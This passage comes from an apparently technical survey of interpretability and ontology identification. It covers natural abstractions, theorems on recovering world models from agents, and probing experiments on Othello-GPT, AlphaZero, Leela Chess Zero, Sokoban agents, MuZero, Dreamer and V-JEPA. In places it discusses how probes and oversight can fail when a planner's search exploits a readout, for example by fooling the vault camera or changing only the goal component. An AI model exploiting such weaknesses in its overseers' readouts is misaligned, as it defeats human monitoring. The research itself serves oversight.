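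Human welfare looks like a much worse candidate. Suppose its two parts are a person's health and friendships. You can't tell how well someone's life is going from a medical record alone or a list of friends alone. Welfare seems to be something like a total, which one component rarely determines. It also fails to mediate between the parts, since a move to another city can affect both in ways that no single welfare score captures. "Nobody has tampered with the camera" has a similar problem, because it requires every component to be intact, and checking one doesn't show that the others are.

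Text may offer a way around this. Two large collections of books would each be enough to learn how people use the word "welfare", so the usage could be natural over text even if welfare is not natural over lives. This helps only systems that learn from text. *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* argues that convergence to human abstractions will probably depend heavily on how closely an AI's data and knowledge match ours. Learning from books also wouldn't settle what welfare is, because people disagree about it. A theory of abstraction might identify the candidate conceptions without choosing between them.

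Critics also object that the definition depends on the choice of variables, because redefining $X_1$ and $X_2$ can create or destroy a natural latent. One reply is that physics supplies a preferred choice. Influences are local, so no sensible learner would combine five distant patches of space into one variable. I find this only partly convincing, since physicists describe a body by its centre of mass, which combines the positions of all its particles.

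There may also be too many natural abstractions. A learner could track a gear's speed and temperature separately, or it could track any weighted sum of the two. Chan, Lang and Jenner's breakdown of the hypothesis includes the claim that most minds use a roughly discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuous family like these weighted sums. They mention Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be very many similar abstractions, or that AI systems may learn too few of the ones we need. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not settle this, because it starts from a concept that already meets the conditions.

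### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

Other theorems start from an agent's competence. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its world works, and that an outsider can extract this knowledge from its choices alone. The result applies even if engineers did not build a world model into the agent.

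The extraction offers the agent a choice of two goals. Suppose pressing a button closes the vault's lock with an unknown probability $p$. The agent must press it 100 times, returning to the same starting state each time, and may aim either for at most $r$ closures or for more than $r$. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. An optimal agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches the median number of closures. If it switches at about 30, $p$ is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete table of transition probabilities.

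Let $n$ be the greatest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle, and suppose it achieves each goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. The estimate $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The guaranteed accuracy improves with longer goals and fewer failures. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error for an event of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.07.

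The bound is nearly useless for rare events. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, the error for an event of probability 0.001 can reach 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A competent vault controller could therefore have a very poor estimate of how often an unusual kind of break-in succeeds. The bound is also trivial for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this type.

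The theorem is proved only for finite worlds with fixed dynamics, where the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. Its competence condition may matter less in practice. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell roughly with the square root of the goal depth.

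*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they observe only partially, provided $\delta<0.5$. But the goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all. This is a serious gap for ontology identification, because excellent performance at "make the camera show a diamond" does not guarantee that the agent represents the diamond.

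An agent can also be optimal at every goal while lacking some causal knowledge. For example, if the state includes both the diamond's position and the camera image, the agent may not know which causes the other. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt rules out this gap for agents that stay capable when the environment itself changes, as a vault controller would have to if its camera were hacked.

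### World models from value functions

Many agents learn a value function, which gives $Q(s,a,g)$, the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing goal $g$. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how to recover a world model from these numbers. The Bellman equation relates the two:

$$Q(s,a,g)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)\big].$$

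$P$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$, $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the value of continuing from $s'$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Ordinary training adjusts $Q$ to fit the world, whereas Letcher and colleagues hold $Q$ fixed and adjust $P$ until the equation holds, which they call P-learning.

Values for one goal may not be enough to work out where a move leads. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a square's value depends on its distance from the exit. Two squares that are each five steps away therefore have the same value, and we can't tell from the values which of them a move leads to. A second goal closer to one square than the other would give them different values.

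In a finite world without randomness, a single goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze is an exception because so many of its squares have equal value. In a finite world with randomness, having as many goals as states is enough, and fewer are needed if each action has only a few possible outcomes. Varying the discount or the agent's policy is not a general substitute for more goals.

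The experiments went better than the theory requires. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model did almost as well as optimal policies even at reaching a target joint velocity, though the original goals had involved only position.

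In a second test, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals, and their extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. This is encouraging for convergence tests, but the two agents shared most of their errors, so agreement between learners can't replace a comparison with the real dynamics.

P-learning does not cover partially observed worlds or agents without Q-values, and nobody has tested it on very large worlds. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a less demanding check: change one detail of a state in the survival game Crafter and record how the predicted value changes. This can show that the agent's value estimates depend on its health, for example, but it doesn't recover the dynamics.

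### Information without a human vocabulary

Both extraction methods need a list of states in advance. Richens and colleagues ask the agent about goals stated in terms of those states, and Letcher and colleagues give P-learning the arm's joint angles and velocities. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that this line of work obtains the world model by querying the agent with a known task or domain index. To ask about "the diamond is in the room", we would need an agent that already accepts this as a goal and pursues it competently. Someone would then have already connected the goal to the diamond, which is the problem we set out to solve.

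Richens and colleagues state that they recover the true dynamics, not the agent's own representation of them. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model instead, but still as a table over the states that the investigator listed. A planner may divide the world differently. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on their purpose.

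Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation between two vocabularies exists, because two natural latents over the same observations determine each other. But it puts no limit on how complicated the translation is, so finding it could be as hard as finding the key to an encrypted file. Recovery up to a rotation is a stronger guarantee, because a modest number of labels is then enough to find the translation.

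The best reply is that networks have limited capacity. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system that has to compress the information it uses for prediction should tend to compute that variable as an intermediate step. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. It seems plausible for a small planner, but a large one may have enough capacity to spread the same information across thousands of numbers.

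## Experiments that look for concepts in game-playing agents

Researchers can measure how complicated the translation is in a real network, and games are a convenient place to start. A short program can compute the true state of any position, so labelling positions takes almost no effort. The strongest game-playing networks also learned without human descriptions of the game, as a planner trained on video would.

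Most of these experiments use probes. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about a concept. To show that the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and check that the network's moves change accordingly.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong coordinates

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips enemy discs trapped in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal next moves from the moves so far, without the board as input. The paper trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of those activations, did poorly, but probes with an extra layer did well. The network therefore seemed to encode the board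 nonlinearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a much simpler encoding. A linear probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player moving.

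A little algebra shows why the original labels caused trouble. For an occupied square, let $m=1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $m=-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t=1$ if black is about to move and $t=-1$ if white is. The colour of the disc is then

$$c=mt,$$

with $1$ for black and $-1$ for white. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. If all four combinations are equally common, $c$ has zero correlation with $m$ and zero correlation with $t$, so a linear probe that has only these two quantities does no better than guessing. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product.

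The researchers had therefore looked for a real concept in the wrong coordinates, although translating to the right ones took only a single multiplication. But the rules of Othello suggest the right labels, and an engineer looking for "nobody has tampered with the camera" has no such rules to consult. Using more flexible probes everywhere isn't a good substitute for knowing the right labels, because a flexible enough probe can compute a concept from raw information by itself, and its success is then weak evidence about the network's own variables.

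The evidence from Othello-GPT is causal as well as correlational. In the 2022 experiments, editing the encoded board changed the network's behaviour in some situations. With the better coordinates, simple vector addition was enough to control the behaviour accurately. Most of this work used small networks, though *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the investigation to seven models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and doesn't try to win, so it isn't a planning agent.

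### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a linear probe at every layer and at many points in the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They compared the results with probes on the raw input and on an untrained network to show how much of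 a probe's accuracy comes from what the network learned.

Many concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became readable. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the difference in piece counts. After 128,000 steps, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values given in chess books. AlphaZero had arrived at something like the human scale without training on human games, which is some evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least in a world with very clear rules.

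One probe of AlphaZero's network was trained to reproduce Stockfish's total score for a position. In all 12 of the extreme errors where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this happens because the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out, while AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to look ahead a little. If so, Stockfish's score has no exact counterpart in AlphaZero, even though both programs evaluate the same board for the same purpose.

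These results are correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show that the network uses the concepts a probe can find. For example, a probe can read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and the score adds almost nothing to a prediction of AlphaZero's evaluation. The network seems to compute this information, or something close to it, but make little direct use of it.

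Probe accuracy usually stopped rising by about layer 10 of 20, so the human concepts explain little of what the second half of the network does. When McGrath and colleagues decomposed the activations without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors in later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. Probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which the paper describes as a drift toward "alien" representations. That description may be too strong, because the deeper layers have to choose a move and could be discarding information they no longer need.

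Separate training runs of AlphaZero also settled on different moves. In one opening position, two of four runs gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a pawn move a probability nearly as high. Many strong players consider the two moves equally good, so the split doesn't show that the runs learned different concepts.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Nobody can train a probe for a concept that has no human label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts and then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector $v$ in the activation space of one layer.

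To find a vector $v$ for a concept, Schut and colleagues write down inequalities that it must satisfy and use convex optimization to find the solution with the smallest $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For a static concept, which is present in a single position, people supply the examples, and the constraint is $v^\top z\ge 0$, where $z$ is the activation for a position that contains the concept. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check that the method works.

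A dynamic concept is one that motivates a sequence of moves, and finding it requires no labels. AlphaZero's search tree contains the line of play it prefers and many lines it considers worse. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and of a worse one. The problem is then

$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad v^\top z_t^+\ \ge\ v^\top z_t^-\quad\text{for all } t\le T.$$

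The solution is a direction in which the preferred line scores higher at every step. Reversing the inequality finds something the plan avoids, such as losing a piece. Schut and colleagues leave out pairs of lines with nearly equal evaluations, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off after a move or two, which narrows down the possible directions.

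For example, suppose a layer has two entries, and $z_t^+-z_t^-$ is $(2,\,0.5)$ at one step and $(1,\,-0.5)$ at the next. If we require the preferred line to win by a margin of at least 1, the solution is $v=(1,0)$, which gives zero weight to the second entry, whose difference is positive at one step and negative at the other. We need a condition like the margin because the all-zero vector satisfies the inequalities above.

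#### The two filters

This procedure produces many vectors, most of them useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues improved their chances of finding useful, unfamiliar ones by starting from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The teachability filter tests whether a concept helps another network play. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collect positions in which the vector's inequalities hold, called prototypes. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train the student to imitate the final version on some prototypes, then test it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's prototypes should improve the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

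The surviving students improved quickly, but when tested on random positions, they also outperformed students trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, so the improvement doesn't show that a student learned one specific concept.

The novelty filter compares activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. Let $P_k^a$ and $P_k^h$ be projections onto $k$ basis directions from each set. The novelty score is

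$$\|v-P_k^h v\|^2-\|v-P_k^a v\|^2,$$

which is positive if AlphaZero's games account for the vector better than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors survived both filters. The score measures what appears in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people know. A player may understand an idea perfectly well and rarely get the chance to use it.

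#### The grandmaster study

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
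|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards. Each element of the plan is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what makes the examples a single concept.

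Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. It had four participants and no control group that practised on other positions, so it can't separate learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. They mention that the training may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The reported standard error also looks too small. They give an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight gains, three ties and two losses in whole puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so this weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

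The experiment also doesn't show that AlphaZero uses these vectors to choose moves. The student and the grandmasters learned from positions and solutions, so the vectors could help select good examples without playing any causal role in the network. The preprint of the same work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), includes a causal test, but on concepts that people had already labelled.

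The result helps ontology identification mostly by enlarging the human vocabulary. Overseers who had learned the planner's concepts might understand why a strange plan works, but they would still need to know what the plan does to the diamond.

### Look-ahead and circuits in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a transformer that plays at grandmaster level even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) credits Jenner and colleagues (2024) with showing that particular attention heads, which move information between squares, help the model look ahead to later moves. The method in the 2026 paper finds the same look-ahead as part of a longer chain of computation.

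Lin and colleagues approximate each part of the network with a layer in which only a few features are active at a time (a relative of the sparse autoencoder). They then remove a feature and record how the probability of a move and the later features change. They link the features that matter into a circuit for that move, and the evidence for the circuit is causal because every link comes from an intervention.

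In the position they study most closely, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A white bishop supports the capture and no black rook defends the square. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a slightly higher probability to a pawn capture.

| Change | Probability of the checkmating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block three features from carrying the bishop's influence to h7 | 23.4% |
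| Copy the "defended by an enemy rook" feature onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature that detects White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

The last two rows are the most impressive. Deleting the network's representation of the pawn had nearly the same effect as deleting the pawn itself, which is strong evidence that the feature was correctly matched to the pawn. The test also helped diagnose a mistake, since a good player would ignore the g2 pawn, which has nothing to do with the checkmate.

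Lin and colleagues studied a single network, and their detailed evidence comes from a small number of positions. Their labels for simple features are excellent. For example, the feature for an enemy knight was active on exactly the squares that contained one. Their labels for tactics are less precise, and the concept "a robber has fooled the camera" is much more like a tactic than like a knight. For one feature labelled as a checkmate target, only 64.5% of its activations fitted the rule they wrote for it.

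### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. The agents in these experiments are recurrent networks from a family called DRC, trained by reinforcement learning. They have no built-in search procedure or separate world model, so any planning they do is learned.

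*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used linear probes to read where an agent intended to walk and where it intended to push boxes. Even a small, single-layer version of the agent appeared to form a plan and refine it over several rounds of internal computation. Adding the probes' vectors to the network's state to alter the plan was very successful at redirecting the agent's own route. It worked less often for the boxes, but still significantly more often than adding random vectors. The plan therefore has a causal effect on what the agent does.

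*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) goes further by examining a DRC agent's weights to work out its algorithm. It links the stored plan to particular channels of the network's state, and the plan's growth to convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that pass information between neighbouring squares. This kind of account could explain why an edit to the plan works and predict the effects of edits that nobody has tried.

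These experiments resemble the SmartVault more than a probe for "black or white" does, because they concern what the agent is about to do. An overseer who can read a plan before the agent acts has a chance to stop it. But these plans are paths on a grid, which a person can check at a glance, unlike the plans in the SmartVault.

### What an exact solver adds

A weakness of the labels in the AlphaZero experiments is that Stockfish's scores are estimates. Chess is unsolved, so nobody knows for certain whether a typical position is winning. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two games for which programs can calculate the best moves exactly, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players race to line up four discs. In Chomp, players take turns removing rectangular chunks from a grid, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses.

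AlphaZero-style agents trained by self-play often failed to choose moves that the solver judged optimal. In 60 complete games of Connect Four, the standard agent chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. On 56 positions reached by random moves, it chose an optimal move 58.9% of the time. On a 10-by-11 Chomp board, it chose optimally in only 47.4% of the moves the solver could judge, although it played well on square boards. These were small experiments with a fixed search budget, so they don't show how often DeepMind's far larger system departs from perfect play.

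Kong and colleagues also trained a version with the solver's moves as extra labels. On the 10-by-11 board, all 793 of its moves across 60 games were optimal, but on random positions it chose an optimal move in only 29 of 35. They suggest that the agent had become brittle on positions that perfect play never reaches. A probe trained on ordinary games could easily fail in the same way, and nobody would find out without a solver.

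An exact solver could also separate two concepts that "this position is winning" might express: that the player wins with perfect play, or that the player will go on to win this game. In the standard agent's Connect Four games, 814 positions were losing for the player about to move, according to the solver, but that player still won from 117 of them because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaZero trains its evaluation on the actual result, so its internal estimate of "winning" could partly reflect the opponent's errors.

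The situation resembles that of the direct translator and the human simulator. Researchers could train a probe on positions where both meanings agree, then test it where they differ. This experiment would take few resources, but it remains to be done, because Kong and colleagues compared only moves and evaluations of games and did not examine the network's activations.

### Games as a testbed for ontology identification

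Games do well on recovery and matching, but they make both easy. AlphaZero's input already contains the exact position of every piece, so a probe only has to find concepts that follow from those positions. Othello-GPT is a harder test because it has to work out the board from the moves. In games, researchers can also write a program to label almost any concept they want to test.

The experiments above applied probes to positions from ordinary games or to plans that an agent formed for its own purposes. None tested whether a probe stays accurate when a search procedure maximises its output. AlphaZero would be a good system for this test. An engineer could replace the goal of winning with a probe's estimate of king safety, let the search find positions with the highest estimate, and use Stockfish to check whether the king is safe in them. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on human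 games, so the search would probably find positions unlike anything in the training data.

AlphaZero's search uses the actual rules of chess, so its predictions of the board are always right. This makes such an experiment easy to interpret, because any failure must come from the readout, as in the vault example.

AlphaZero is a poor model of the planners that would replace language models, because it doesn't have to learn how the world changes and an engineer can define a goal directly in terms of pieces and squares without finding either in the activations. The Sokoban agents are more realistic because they had to learn the effects of their actions, but they have no separate predictor that an engineer could attach a goal to. MuZero and Dreamer come closer because they learn a model of how their environment changes and plan or train inside it.

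People also don't disagree about concepts in games the way they disagree about human welfare. Chess players argue about whether a king is safe, but they can usually settle the argument by playing on. No agreed result would settle what makes a person's life go well, so success in finding chess concepts is weak evidence that the same methods could find welfare in a planner.

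## Experiments on agents that learn their own world model

AlphaZero was given the rules of the games it played. An agent that has to learn how the world responds to its actions may keep in its latent state only what its training objective rewards.

### What each kind of training preserves

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being told the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. One encodes recent observations into a latent state, one predicts the next latent state and reward after an action, and one outputs a policy and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does. Training runs the predictions five steps ahead and penalises errors in reward, value and policy. Nothing requires the latent state to match the real state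 of the game, or to hold enough information to redraw the screen.

DreamerV3 learns a policy inside futures that its world model simulates. According to *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), the model's latent state must predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation, so the model has to reconstruct the screen image. Joint-embedding models such as LeWorldModel (LeWM) and V-JEPA 2 instead predict the encoder's output for later or hidden parts of the input. The division is not a strict one, since *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two variants of Dreamer that match embeddings instead of reconstructing the image.

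| Agent | Main training targets | Variables most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Those that don't affect reward |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value, next latent state | Those that don't affect reward |
| DreamerV3 | Image, reward, end of episode | Those that occupy very few pixels |
| LeWM, V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings of later or hidden input | Those that are hard to predict or have little effect |

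A diamond that covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 image is about 0.1% of the pixels DreamerV3 has to reproduce, so blurring it adds very little to the network's reconstruction error.

### Value-equivalent models

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of models like MuZero's. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

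$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big],$$

where $\pi$ picks the action $a$, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later reward. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and a vase stands in the hallway. The state has two yes-or-no variables: whether the robot has delivered the parcel, and whether the vase is upright. The robot can deliver the parcel by going through the hallway, which knocks over the vase, or through the garden, which leaves it upright. Delivering the parcel earns a reward of 1, and nothing else affects the reward.

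A false model could predict that the vase always stays upright. If $v$ depends only on the parcel, this model and the true one both give $1+\gamma v(\text{delivered})$ for the hallway, and they are value equivalent for every policy and every such $v$. In all eight combinations of the four states and two actions, the model can predict anything about the vase without losing this equivalence. It could also leave the vase out, and then no probe on its predictions could recover what happened to the vase.

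If we add a function that is 1 when the vase is upright and 0 otherwise, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the true model gives $1+0.9\times0=1$ for the hallway and the false model gives 1.9, so the two models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as we add policies and functions. In a finite world, only the true dynamics remain once there are as many independent functions as states and as many independent policies as actions. Letcher and colleagues needed values for several goals to recover a world model for a closely related reason.

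Value equivalence allows a model to leave out the vase but doesn't require it. Limited capacity pushes the model to leave it out, and Grimm and colleagues consider this a benefit because it frees capacity for what planning needs. That is reasonable if the reward captures everything people care about, but alignment researchers doubt that it does.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a world model for Sokoban could drop a detail that had no effect on the game. They painted one empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. To help ensure that the world model represented the tile, they added a penalty for errors in the predicted picture of the level. When they cut the network's channels from 128 to 32, the blue tile disappeared from the model's predictions even with the penalty.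 Designers can therefore train a world model to predict more than reward, and in this game doing so didn't harm the agent's play, but a model that is too small may still drop whatever contributes least to its loss.

### Decoding MuZero's predictions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They attached a decoder that turns latent states back into boards or screens. The decoder made no consistent difference to how well the agents played.

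The decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed good for a few predicted moves, but were blurry by about 20 moves. The decoded Atari screens were worse, especially for small moving objects. The decoder could not show Breakout's ball even before any prediction, and Pacman and the ghosts were unclear. Errors grew quickly beyond five steps, the furthest the model was unrolled in training.

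The ball may be in the latent state even when it is missing from the decoded image. The Breakout agent averaged about 359 points, which would be very hard without tracking the ball, so the decoder probably failed to extract it. However, Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, which pushes visual information into the latent state, so an ordinary MuZero could be less readable than theirs.

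### Probes on learned simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two models that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion. The figures below are for Breakout and show the highest share of variance ($R^2$) that a linear probe explained at any layer.

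| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score mean very little, because a linear probe can recover both directly from the pixels. The result for the ball matters more, but the probes still recover its vertical position poorly. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes explained at least 95% of the variance in the ball's position.

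Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of about 0.97. He takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions. The evidence is weak, because larger pushes in a random direction would probably also change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no such control. The measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved as expected from the probe.

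A planner needs memory when the diamond is out of view, and single frames can't test that. DreamerV3's memory is a recurrent state carried from step to step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, cite a 2025 workshop paper by Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda that reverse-engineers this memory into sparse representations and circuits. Such a circuit would be a good place to look for the representation of an object the camera can't see. Older models had trouble even with visible objects. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) reports that DreamerV2 distorted objects' shapes and changed their colours when it predicted 35 frames from the previous 15.

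### Physics in video models

V-JEPA models learn from video without labels for physical quantities. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) found that they distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, and that even a model trained on one week of video performed above chance. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) investigated how V-JEPA 2 and a pixel-reconstructing model, VideoMAE-v2, represent physics.

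One study trained probes at every layer to detect physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. A planner usually works with the encoder's final output, so it may be using this information at a layer where probes detect it less accurately.

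Joseph and colleagues then used synthetic videos of a single ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the encoder. Direction was spread over 40 to 50 independent components of the activations. Editing one component left the decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target on average, close to the 90 degrees expected by chance. Editing all of them brought the error below half a degree. The edits changed what the probes decoded from the encoder, but Joseph and colleagues did not test whether the edits changed a prediction of the future.

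The directions used to judge whether a video was possible barely overlapped with those that encoded motion, no more than random directions would. Both tasks did, however, rely on attention between nearby patches. Suppressing this attention at this depth cut the $R^2$ for direction of motion from 0.97 to 0.14 and accuracy on impossible videos from 78% to 62%, but hardly affected the classification of still images.

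Direction is spread across 40 components, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find one latent number per physical variable. A probe can still read direction well, but a goal defined through just one of those components would be fragile. The components agree on ordinary videos, but a search process could find a plan that changes only the component in the goal and leaves the rest encoding the opposite direction. The evidence covers only encoders trained by masking parts of a video, and Joseph and colleagues warn that a synthetic ball may not represent natural scenes.

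### Faithful dynamics

Everything so far mostly concerns what a latent state contains. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test whether it also changes correctly. Let $F$ be the true dynamics, $\hat F$ the learned dynamics, and $E(s)$ the latent state that the encoder produces when the world is in state $s$. They call a model faithful if

$$\hat F(E(s),a)=E(F(s,a))\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

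and if different states always have different latent states. The equation is an equivariance condition: acting in the world and then encoding gives the same result as encoding first and then predicting.

To measure violations, they introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode and predicts $H$ steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. Its prediction $\hat z_H$ is then compared with $z_H$, the encoding of what the camera actually recorded:

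$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum\|z_H-\hat z_H\|^2}{\sum\|z_H-\bar z_H\|^2}.$$

The sums run over episodes, and $\bar z_H$ is the average encoding. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores zero. An encoder that discards most of the world can also lead to a high score, because it leaves little to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes to read the physical state.

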